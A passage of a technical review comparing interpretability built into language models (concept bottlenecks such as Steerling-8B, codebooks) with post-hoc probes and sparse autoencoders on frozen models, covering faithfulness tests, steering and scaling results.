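# Interpretable Discrete Representations: Trained into a Language Model or Found in a Frozen One

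## Built-in representations and readings of a frozen model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Between input and output, it computes with long lists of numbers, and ordinary training does not require any of them to mean something to a person. Interpretability researchers try to attach meanings to these numbers in two ways. Some train a model to compute through units that people can read, called built-in representations, such as entries in a fixed list or named concepts. Others train the model in the usual way, freeze it so that its weights (the numbers set in training) no longer change, and then fit a smaller tool, called a post-hoc method, to the numbers it computes.

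In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) class a design as built-in, or "intrinsic", if its readable parts lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. A tool fitted afterwards is not on that path. The distinction is less clear when some of a model's computation can bypass its readable units. Gao and colleagues still class such models as intrinsic, but accept that the explanation then covers only part of the computation.

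### Hidden states and superposition

At each layer, the model holds one vector per token, called the hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. It starts as a vector looked up for the token alone. Each layer then adds the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and of a feedforward step, which transforms the token's own hidden state. The hidden state at "bank" therefore starts out the same in "the river bank" and "the investment bank", then changes as attention brings in information from "river" or "investment". After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state h with a vector W_y for each candidate token y. The result is the token's logit, the score from which the model computes its probability.

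Single entries of these vectors, and single neurons generally, are poor units of explanation. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

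For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries and the model must record whether a sentence is in French, whether it names a month and whether it concerns law. The model can use three directions 120 degrees apart, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only "French" is on, the state is (1, 0). Its product with the French direction is 1 and with each of the others −0.5, so a reader that ignores negative values gets the right answer. With "French" and "month" both on, the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the reader is still right. With all three on, the vectors sum to zero and the reader detects none of them. Superposition therefore works only while few features are active together. It remains a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons come to respond to mixed concepts even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

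### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the hidden states of a frozen model. Someone has to choose the property and supply the labels. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes a typical case. Researchers train a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, freeze it, and run new sentences through it. They then train a separate classifier to tell from the resulting vectors whether the main verb is in the past or present tense. If the classifier does well on sentences it has not seen, the vectors carry information about tense.

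A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the hidden state has entries, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. An encoder turns the hidden state h into a list of strengths z, most of them zero, and a decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

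where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how heavily sparsity counts. Because the second term charges for every unit of strength, it also makes active features look weaker than they are. Top-k versions avoid this by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.

Barez and colleagues use the word "bank" to show how a dictionary's features can depend on its size. A small dictionary may have a single feature that is active on both senses of the word, while a larger one may have an "investment bank" feature and a "river bank" feature. A person or another language model adds these names after training, usually after looking at the passages on which each feature is most active. The loss above does not reward a feature for having a correct name or for affecting the model's output.

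### Codebooks and concept bottlenecks

A codebook is a learned list of vectors, called codes. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) compare a vector inside the network with every code by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them), then replace the vector with the sum of the k closest codes. For example, the vector (3, 1) has similarities of about 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89 to the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With k = 1, the rest of the network receives (1, 0), which loses the smaller entry. An SAE feature can be weakly or strongly active, but a code is either on or off, so the representation is discrete. The codes have no names until someone guesses what they represent. If a code comes on mainly at words like "candle", "matches" and "lighters", a reader might guess that it has to do with fire. Researchers can also fit a codebook, or simple clusters, to a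 frozen model, so a representation that uses codes is not necessarily built in.

A concept bottleneck model maps its input to a list of concepts named before training and predicts from those concepts alone. Given the review "superb acting, but the film drags", it might assign 0.9 to "praises the acting" and 0.8 to "complains about length", then compute a star rating from the two numbers. Training uses one loss for the concepts and one for the rating, so it needs correct labels for both.

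No fixed list of concepts covers everything in ordinary text, so language models of this type usually add a residual channel, which carries whatever the concepts do not account for. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B this way. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they write the logit of a token as a sum of one contribution per concept plus a residual. For the word "goal", a logit of 3.0 might be the sum of 2.1 from "sports", 0.3 from "politics" and 0.6 from the residual channel. The sum is exact, but that does not guarantee that the concepts' names are right. A concept's value can also carry information that is not part of its stated meaning, a problem called leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that carries hidden information about gender.

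### Three uses of "end-to-end"

Papers on all of these methods describe training as "end-to-end", but they mean different things by it. The important distinction here is which weights change during training.

Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks into a pretrained model as a bottleneck, then finetune the model and codebooks together on the original next-token loss plus a term that keeps the codes near the vectors they replace. Madsen and colleagues include their concept module during pretraining, arguing that pretraining shapes representations from the start, whereas finetuning restructures existing ones. Both methods produce a new model, and an explanation of it may not hold for the model that ordinary training would have produced.

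Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, freeze the language model and train only an SAE. They feed the SAE's reconstruction through the remaining layers and penalise the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original ones. In GPT-2 small, this SAE needed 28 active features per token, while a standard SAE needed 69 for about the same damage to the model's predictions. However, it moved the hidden states in later layers much further from their original values, which suggests that the reconstruction may produce the right output through computations the unmodified model does not use. Braun and colleagues therefore added a version that also penalises changes in the later layers, which needed 37 active features per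 token.

The third use is in an interpreter, a separate model trained to predict another model's behaviour. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder that reads hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps, for each token, the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights, receives only those concepts and learns to predict the text that follows. After further training, the decoder answers questions about what the first model is doing. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pass on concepts that are useful for many questions. The Llama model under study is not trained. Of the three procedures, only training a network together with its bottleneck changes the model being explained.

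### Four senses of "differ"

A built-in representation and a post-hoc reading can differ in the information they hold. For example, a probe may recover verb tense from a hidden state but not from the code that replaces it. The two representations can also hold the same information but differ in whether the model uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal unit to see how the output changes. An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that such interventions reveal.

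Built-in representations and readings of a frozen model can differ in whether retraining gives the same units. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features recur when only the random seed changes, and that frequent, clear-cut features are the most stable. Braun and colleagues found more consistency in GPT-2 small, where two standard SAEs with different seeds learned similar features, as did two SAEs trained with a penalty on changes in later layers. SAEs trained on the output alone differed considerably between seeds. Studies use different models, dictionaries and ways of matching features, so a stability figure from one should not be applied to another. A concept bottleneck keeps the same list of names across runs by design, but the vector for "sports" could still encode different information in different runs.

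The human label for a feature can also be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe an SAE feature for words that start with S that does not activate on "short", because a feature specific to that word activates instead. Someone who looked only at the S feature's strongest examples would miss this. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rate a label backed only by selected examples as weak evidence and call for tests on near misses and counterexamples. They treat usefulness as a separate question, since a feature can help to sort or steer text without explaining how the model works.

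### A case where information is present but unused

The most confusing of these differences is between holding information and using it. Suppose a model must choose between "is" and "are", and its hidden state is two numbers, (a, b). The entry a is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The entry b is +1 if the sentence is a question and −1 otherwise. The score of "are" minus the score of "is" equals 2a, so b does not affect the choice.

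A probe with weights (0, 1) reads without error the value of b, which encodes whether the sentence is a question. The model's choice of verb does not depend on b. Setting b to zero changes the state (1, 1) to (1, 0), but the score stays at 2 and the model still writes "are". The other three possible states behave in the same way. If a is set to zero instead, the model no longer favors either verb.

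Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, make the same point with a simple network built so that a probe finds information that has no causal role. Their test, the interchange intervention, replaces an internal value with the one from a run on another input, instead of with zero. For example, a network that adds three numbers might hold the sum of the first two at some location. The test runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but inserts at that location the value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

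Probes can also recover information that a trained network did not need for its task. Ravichander and colleagues trained sentence models on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison on the full training set, starting the same type of network from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from about 82% to 61%.

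A probe can also find the wrong direction for a property that the model does use. In a variant of the example, a equals the subject's number (+1 or −1) plus a little noise, while b equals the number times 0.01, with no noise. The output still depends on a alone. A least-squares probe for number will have weights (0, 100), because they give zero error, but editing the state along that direction will not change the verb. Adding a penalty on large weights rules out the weight of 100 and shifts the probe's weight to a.

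*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives the general rule that, for uncorrelated directions, a probe's weight on each direction is that direction's covariance with the target divided by the sum of its variance and a penalty term. Without the penalty, a direction that barely varies can receive a huge weight. In a small transformer, the penalised probe that did best under intervention had about 42 times the decoding error of the unpenalised probe, but steering with the unpenalised probe produced about 110 times as much output error. In Llama-2-7B, where the target was a person's year of birth, the unpenalised probe also decoded better, but intervening along it left the error at 13.7, the same as doing nothing, while intervening along the penalised probe reduced it to 7.1.

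Interventions can also give misleading results. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which can be shown in the two-number model by adding a third entry, c, to the state. This entry is always zero in normal operation, and the score is now 2a + 4c. The edit replaces a singular statement's value along the direction halfway between b and c with a question's value. This raises c from 0 to 1 and the score from −2 to 2, so "is" becomes "are". It looks as if the model uses b, but the score changed through c, which has no effect in normal operation. The opposite error is also possible, because if two entries do the same job, removing one may change nothing even though the model uses both.

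A claim that a model uses a representation must also specify which output the representation affects. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Swapping the whole hidden state at one layer strongly affected which answer the model mentioned next in its reasoning, but its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The experiment was exploratory and does not establish that the final answer is insensitive to that state.

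### Three positions

Madsen and colleagues argue that claims about readable units can be guaranteed only if the model was trained to compute through those units. Defenders of post-hoc work argue that ordinary training already leaves readable structure in the hidden states, and that tools fitted to the frozen model can find and test it. Critics of trained concepts argue that naming a unit during training does not establish what information it carries or how the model uses it, so built-in units need the same tests as any others.

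## The case that built-in concepts support stronger claims

Madsen and colleagues argue in detail for built-in concepts. They work at Guide Labs, the company that trained and released Steerling-8B, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Ordinary training rewards a language model only for predicting text, so proponents of built-in concepts argue that probes and SAEs search a finished model for structure that training was not designed to create. They accept that the search can succeed in particular cases but object that nothing guarantees it will, citing SAEs whose features change with the random seed. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* makes the same argument about control, saying that post-hoc tools look for controllable concepts in a model "that might never have them to begin with".

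Two training runs can produce models that predict equally well but compute differently, so a correct explanation of one may not hold for the other. If every run builds in the same list of concepts and the same way of calculating their contributions, people can at least read all the resulting models in the same terms. However, researchers could get the same benefit by training one fixed set of probes on several ordinary models.

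Gao and colleagues make a milder case, noting that an SAE only approximates a hidden state. They agree that interventions on frozen models give good evidence about individual components, but consider the results too fine-grained to combine easily into an account of what the whole model does.

Readable structure may help a model predict text, so a model could learn it even though the ordinary loss has no term for readability. The argument therefore supports a claim about guarantees, and its strength depends on what a model with built-in concepts can guarantee.

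### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a card that describes for people what the variable represents. The card holds a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. They set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable.

Three of the conditions concern cause and effect. Nativeness requires the variable to be part of the computation that produces the output. Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. For example, if "sports" contributes 0.9 to the logit of "goal", removing "sports" should lower that logit by 0.9. Formally,

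|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ is the observed change in the logit, Δ̂ℓ is the predicted change and ξ is the permitted error. Validity requires the change to leave the model in a kind of state that its training covered. If the "sports" variable normally lies between 0 and 1, setting it to 0.8 is valid and setting it to 50 is not.

The other two conditions concern meaning. Interpretation requires the card to describe accurately what the variable encodes. A leaky concept fails this condition even if it meets the first three. Coverage requires the concepts to account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction and the remainder to be reported. The definition does not set values for ξ and ζ, so calling a model inherently interpretable means little until someone specifies both. Madsen and colleagues also limit the claim to specified kinds of explanation and do not suggest that people can understand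 the entire model.

Steerling-8B has an advantage in validity when measuring which input words mattered. It is a diffusion language model, trained to restore random tokens hidden behind a mask symbol. Replacing an input word with the mask therefore gives the model a kind of input it saw in training, whereas a next-token model usually has no trained symbol for a missing word. A masked model without concepts would have the same advantage. The advantage also only partly applies to the input scores that Steerling-8B produces, which add up the logit's sensitivity at points on a straight line between the mask's vector and the word's vector. Training covers only the two ends of that line.

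### The concept library

The team first built an annotation system called Atlas to label the training text with concepts. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each a few sentences long, and had a language model attach free-form tags to every chunk. They then clustered the tags, named the clusters and removed duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, including tones such as "analytical" and topics such as "genetic alteration methodologies". They trained a classifier on these concepts and used it to label about 11 billion chunks of training text.

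To check the names, annotators first read lists of words that are unusually common in chunks with a given concept. They found 17% of these lists incoherent and another 27% borderline. In a second round, eight annotators rated candidate names for 34 concepts without knowing where each name came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and two kinds of deliberately wrong but related names averaged 2.72 and 2.08.

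This is good evidence that the sampled names suit their word lists. It covers only the cards, which existed before the model, so it does not test whether a variable inside Steerling-8B matches its card.

### From hidden state to logit

Two small networks, called heads, read Steerling-8B's hidden state h after the last of its 32 layers. The known head gives each of the 33,732 library concepts an activation between 0 and 1. The unknown head does the same for 101,196 further concepts that have no labels and acquire whatever role training gives them. Every concept also has its own learned vector. The module multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results:

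k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ  and  û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

Here kᵢ and uⱼ are activations, and Kᵢ and Uⱼ are the concepts' vectors. The residual is ε = h − k̂ − û. The output head, which turns the hidden state into logits, receives the sum of the three parts. Because it only takes dot products, the logit of a token y splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

For example, if the hidden state is (2, 1) and the output vector for "goal" is (1, 0.5), the logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. This logit might divide among two known concepts and one unknown concept as follows.

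| Part | Activation | Vector | Activation × vector | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sports" | 0.9 | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.90 |
| "Politics" | 0.1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.05 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Residual | – | – | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.80 |
| Total | | | (2, 1) | 2.50 |

Setting "sports" to zero and leaving the other parts alone lowers the logit by exactly 0.9, to 1.6. This works only if the residual keeps its old value. If the module recalculated the residual as whatever was missing from h, it would grow by (0.9, 0) and cancel the edit.

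The full model has far more terms. After pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, it went through a shorter stage, called mid-training, on another 150 billion. From mid-training on, the module uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones for each token, so a logit has at most 160 concept terms plus the residual.

### How the module learns

Madsen and colleagues train the model with a weighted sum of four losses. The language-modelling loss rewards correct predictions of the masked tokens from the concept module's output.

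The concept loss compares the known activations with the Atlas labels. Each label marks a concept as present somewhere in a chunk without identifying the word, so the module first calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once. If the activations of "sports" at three masked tokens are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. One strongly active token is enough to satisfy the loss, so the labels train the model to recognize which chunks are about sports, but not which word in a chunk should carry the concept.

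The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce the part of the hidden state that the correctly labelled known concepts do not account for. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the two do not duplicate information. In pretraining, both losses update only the unknown head, not the layers that produce the hidden state. In this respect the unknown concepts resemble an SAE fitted during the model's training instead of afterwards.

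In teacher forcing, the module replaces the known head's predictions with the correct labels, all the time at the start, half of the time by the middle of pretraining and never by the end of mid-training. This protects the model from a poorly trained known head. It also limits leakage, because the language-modelling loss cannot push extra information into a value that the label has fixed. In tests on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, phasing out the labels completely during pretraining left language performance unchanged, but the match between concept vectors and their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when half of the forcing remained. The way a concept module is trained can therefore change the quality of its concepts without affecting language performance.

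The other device, residual dropout, randomly removes some of the residual during training to keep the model from depending on it. The dropout rate was 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 in mid-training.

### Any dictionary gives an exact sum

The decomposition is exact only because ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts must add up to h, as Madsen and colleagues state in an appendix. Unless someone edits a concept, the finished model produces the same logits as it would if h bypassed the concept module and went straight to the output head.

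An ordinary frozen model allows the same sum. The hidden state (2, 1) can be split using a meaningless direction, such as (0, 1) with a strength of 0.7. That part contributes 0.35 to the logit of "goal", and the remainder, (2, 0.3), contributes 2.15, so the total is again 2.5. Removing the first part lowers the logit by exactly 0.35. Because the output head is linear, any dictionary fitted to the vector that enters it will pass this test for edits at that point, without special training, as long as the leftover part stays in the sum. An outside commentator made a related point in a forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, that described the design as a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder in front of its output head.

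Joint training could still be valuable. The concept loss can reshape the model's hidden states, which a probe cannot do. Residual dropout trains the model to predict from its concepts when some of the residual is missing. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), offers some evidence that this matters. It reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks.

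A finished model can do some tasks without its residual, but a model trained without one learned less well. Madsen and colleagues compared two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, one trained with the residual and one without it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, the model without the residual levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the other and 25% for guessing. Its validation loss was also higher from the start and stayed higher. The team kept the residual in the final configuration of Steerling-8B.

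### How much the named concepts carry

If the sum is exact for any dictionary, coverage becomes the more informative condition. The measure used for it is called concept contribution:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

In the example above, this is (0.95 + 0.75) / 2.5 = 0.68. For Steerling-8B, the average after mid-training is 0.876, which leaves about 12% for the residual.

The measure takes absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other still count in full. If the known concepts contribute +5, the unknown ones −4 and the residual +1, the score is 0.9, even though the residual accounts for half of the total logit of 2.

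The score also combines known and unknown concepts. In the example, the score is 68%, but the named concepts contribute only 0.95 of 2.5, or 38%. The published results for Steerling-8B do not separate the two groups, so neither the figure of 0.876 nor the figure of over 84% that Guide Labs gave at the release shows how much of a typical prediction passes through named concepts from the library.

The missing split matters because three quarters of the module's concepts are unknown. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that the company identifies these by the output tokens their vectors promote most. These interpretations are post hoc, so they need checking just as labels on SAE features do.

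One ablation suggests that concept contribution partly measures how well the dictionary copies the hidden state. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues replaced the full table of unknown vectors with a compressed version about 15 times smaller. Language performance stayed the same, but concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. A researcher could calculate the same score for an SAE fitted to the last layer of a frozen model, and a larger SAE would probably score higher.

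### Steering before the last layer

Edits just before the output head change the logits predictably, but the changes can still surprise someone who knows only a concept's name. When the team subtracted the vector for "academic and commercial publishing", the logits of publishing words fell as intended, but those of "problem" and "breakpoints" rose because the vector had been lowering them. A reader could have predicted both effects from the sum, but only the first from the label. The team's method for suppressing a concept now lowers the logits of only the tokens that the concept promotes.

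To make the model write about a concept, Guide Labs intervenes earlier. It scales the concept's vector to length one, multiplies it by a strength γ and adds it to the hidden state at every layer from a chosen one onwards. Later attention and feedforward steps transform the added vector nonlinearly, so the exact sum no longer predicts the result. Guide Labs criticises activation patching (replacing internal values with values from another run) because changing two directions together may not give the sum of their separate effects. Its own method has the same limitation when the change passes through several layers.

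Madsen and colleagues tested this kind of steering after pretraining, with 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for concept presence and text quality. Steering scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality, while putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. The harmonic mean of the two scores was higher for prompting (1.16) than for steering (1.02). About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The team attributed both problems to the model not having been trained with such injections. Under the five conditions, the concepts were native but the intervention was not valid.

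Mid-training therefore included four short steering phases, in which the team injected concepts and rewarded the model for activating them and for using their characteristic words. Afterwards the model scored 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality. Its combined score of 1.15 was almost level with the earlier result for prompting. Some of the gain came from other parts of mid-training. In a shorter experiment, presence rose to 1.21 without any steering phases. Adding them raised presence only to 1.24 but raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14, with little change on ordinary benchmarks.

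In this case, training achieved something that the architecture alone did not. Building vectors into a model also does little to guarantee that people can use them to control it, since this model had used these vectors throughout pretraining and still responded badly when someone amplified them.

### The scaling study

Critics have long suspected that built-in concepts make a model less capable, and that this disadvantage grows with model size. Madsen and colleagues tested this with next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. They trained all four families on the same data at four compute budgets spanning about three orders of magnitude, with four to six model sizes per budget.

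For each family, they fitted a power law in which the lowest achievable validation loss is proportional to compute raised to an exponent. For next-token models, the exponent was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. Ten times more compute therefore lowered the loss of next-token models by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them, and that of diffusion models by about 11% and 15%.

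The models with concepts improved faster with scale, but this does not mean that concepts help prediction, because the concept library has the same size in every model. With a backbone of only 10 million parameters, the module makes up about 89% of the total, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest concept models therefore start at a disadvantage, which makes the later improvement look steeper. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the module adds a small, fixed amount to the loss, not one that grows with scale. The results fit that conclusion, but each curve rests on four points, and the distortion is greatest at the small end. The study includes no 8B model trained on the same data without the module, which would show the module's effect at full size directly. From the smaller models, Madsen and colleagues predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual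 loss was somewhat worse, at 2.72.

They also fitted curves to four measures of interpretability. The table compares the values predicted from compute with those of Steerling-8B after mid-training and after a final stage of training to follow instructions.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
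| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Label alignment (1–5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

All four measures improved with compute in both model families with concepts. The fits have R² values of 0.49 to 0.75, so compute explains about half to three quarters of the variation between models. Treating model size and training tokens separately raises the range to 0.62–0.94. However, this second fit predicted an independence loss of 0.62 for Steerling-8B, which did better than one forecast and much worse than the other. The independence loss also rose sharply late in pretraining and again during instruction training, so more training does not reliably separate the known concepts from the unknown ones.

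The concept loss is hard to judge because it averages over 33,732 concepts, almost all of them absent from any given chunk. If each chunk had ten labels, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,732, would already have a loss of about 0.003. Guide Labs also reports a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text. Roughly, this means that given one passage with a concept and one without, the model gives the passage with the concept a higher score 96% of the time. The correct answers are Atlas labels, so the test measures agreement with another model's annotations.

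Label alignment is the most interesting of the four, since no loss in pretraining directly rewarded it. A language model rates how well a concept's name and description match the tokens that its vector promotes most. The score was already 3.73 before mid-training, when the steering phases began to reward characteristic words. This suggests that joint training tends to give named concepts effects on the output that fit their labels. It does not show that a concept becomes active in the right passages, or that its value carries no other information.

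### Capability and the missing comparison

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 51.6% before instruction training. Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B score slightly less, at 48.2% and 49.3%. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and LLaDA 8B score between 60% and 62%, and OLMo 2 7B scores 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues estimate that these models used 2 to 16 times more compute, and describe the average gap as about 10%. The gap varies widely by task. LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model, scores 70.5% on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B scores 70.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, LLaDA scores 65.9% and Steerling-8B 46.4%. After instruction training, Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on a partly different set of six benchmarks, against about 55% for LLaDA and Llama 3.

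These results show that a model can include a large concept module and still be useful. They cannot show how much the module affects performance, because the models being compared also differ in data, compute and training methods. The other models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison does not show how the design would perform in a much stronger model.

The central claim has a similar gap. Madsen and colleagues write that a model with interpretability built in should be measurably more interpretable than one without it. Their scaling study could test this, since two of its four model families have no concept module. They compare the families on language-modelling loss, but report the interpretability measures only for the two with concepts. They also do not compare Steerling-8B's concepts with probes or SAEs on a matched ordinary model.

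Such a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could freeze the ordinary models, train a known head and an unknown head on their final hidden states with the same Atlas labels, and calculate the same four measures. If the frozen models scored much lower, that would be strong evidence that training around concepts changes what a model represents. If they scored about the same, most of Steerling-8B's readability would come from the labels and the linear output head, neither of which requires retraining the model.

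## The case that a frozen model already holds the structure

Defenders of post-hoc methods would expect ordinary models to do fairly well in such a comparison. Topic, tense and sentiment all help to predict the next word, so training for prediction alone should produce hidden states that differ systematically between, say, a match report and a market report. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) fitted a codebook, without labels, to the hidden states of a frozen Qwen model as it classified news stories. One code was active mainly on the names of baseball players, another on football clubs such as Everton and Arsenal, and another on words like "clinical", "cancer" and "vaccine". *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) also reports that some SAE features form parallelograms, in which the difference between one pair of features matches the difference between another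 pair.

Reading a frozen model also has a practical advantage, because researchers can study the model people use. Huang and colleagues study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as Meta released it. If someone tricks that model into giving instructions for a bomb, an account of the concepts in Steerling-8B is of little help. Researchers lose this advantage if they replace the model's hidden states with a tool's reconstruction of them. When Braun and colleagues inserted a standard SAE halfway through GPT-2 small, the model's loss rose from 3.14 to about 3.28, so findings about the altered model may not hold for the original.

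In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) argues that when a tool is fitted to a frozen model, any structure in the tool's codes comes from the model, because the tool cannot alter the model's hidden states. By contrast, if concept labels shaped a model's training, its hidden states may have a direction for "sports" because the trainers put one there.

A code computed only from a frozen model's hidden state cannot carry more information about the input than the hidden state does, so any information the code carries about the input was already there. This does not show that the model already held the discrete units, because a codebook produces codes whatever the data look like. For example, eight codes fitted to points spread evenly around a circle will divide it into eight arcs, although nothing in the data marks the boundaries.

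### Concept bottlenecks and SAEs as dictionaries

If ordinary training already produces the structure that people care about, the features an SAE finds should overlap with the concepts people label. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, tested this on images. They first argue that concept bottlenecks and SAEs solve the same problem under different constraints. Both start from a matrix A, which holds one row of network activations per image, and both learn a dictionary of directions and a set of strengths that cannot be negative. An SAE chooses its dictionary D and strengths Z so that

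A ≈ ZD, with few non-zero strengths per image

A concept bottleneck computes the strengths for an image with activations a as

ĉ = σ(aWᵀ + b)

where each row of W is one concept's direction, b is a vector of offsets and σ squeezes every result into the range from 0 to 1. Because training also fits W to the concept labels, the SAE's constraint is sparsity and the bottleneck's is agreement with labels.

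Because strengths cannot be negative, a dictionary can produce only some vectors. Rocchi and colleagues call this set the dictionary's concept cone:

C_D = {α₁D₁ + … + α_cD_c, with every αᵢ ≥ 0}

For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (1, 1) contains (3, 1), which is twice the first direction plus the second, but not (0, 1), which would need a strength of −1 for the first direction. If a labelled concept's direction lies inside the SAE's cone, some combination of SAE features can express it.

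The two methods share a cone but use their directions differently. An SAE adds up its directions to rebuild the activations, while a concept bottleneck uses its directions only to compute scores for the classifier. The experiments with penalised probes showed that the direction that best predicts a property can differ from the one the network uses.

Rocchi and colleagues measure the overlap in several ways. Coverage is the share of the concept directions' squared length that the SAE's cone can reproduce. R² measures how well a linear formula predicts the concept strengths from the SAE's strengths. Top-k F1 measures how well an image's most active features match its most active concepts. Alignment measures how closely SAE features match individual concepts in direction and in the images that activate them. The table compares a trained SAE with one that has random weights, for a vision transformer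 on ImageNet (photographs of everyday objects and animals) and CUB (photographs of birds).

| Measure | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | CUB, trained | CUB, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.195 | 0.750 |
| R² | 0.763 | 0.204 | 0.807 | 0.707 |
| Top-k F1 | 0.172 | 0.047 | 0.129 | 0.073 |
| Alignment | 0.343 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

On ImageNet, the trained SAE retains most of the information in the labelled concepts but divides it up differently, so a formula that combines many features predicts the concepts well, while individual features match them only loosely. On CUB, a random dictionary nearly matches the trained SAE on R² and equals it on alignment. Much of the apparent agreement between features and concepts there therefore does not depend on what the SAE learned.

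Coverage is misleading by itself, as Rocchi and colleagues acknowledge. Combinations of random directions can reach almost anything. In the superposition example, the cone of the three directions 120 degrees apart fills the whole plane, so they would fully cover any concept. Rocchi and colleagues still cite coverage as one reason to favour two SAE types, the standard one and JumpReLU, which sets a minimum strength for each feature. On bird images with the DINOv2 network, both types have a coverage of 0.75, but a random dictionary has 0.74. R² is better evidence for the two types, since both score 0.94, compared with 0.86 for a top-k SAE and 0.77 for the random dictionary.

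The study cannot show whether joint training helps, because it compares both dictionaries on one fixed set of activations. If an ordinary network gives the same activations to a bird with a hooked beak and one with a straight beak, no dictionary fitted afterwards can separate the two, but a concept loss applied during the network's training could make their activations differ. The results also come from image networks, so the overlap may be different in a language model.

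### Codes fitted to frozen hidden states

Yu and colleagues work with language models. Their method, VQLC, passes each last-layer hidden state h through a small encoder, replaces the result z with the nearest of about 400 codes, e, and trains a decoder to recover h from the code. The loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25‖z − e‖²
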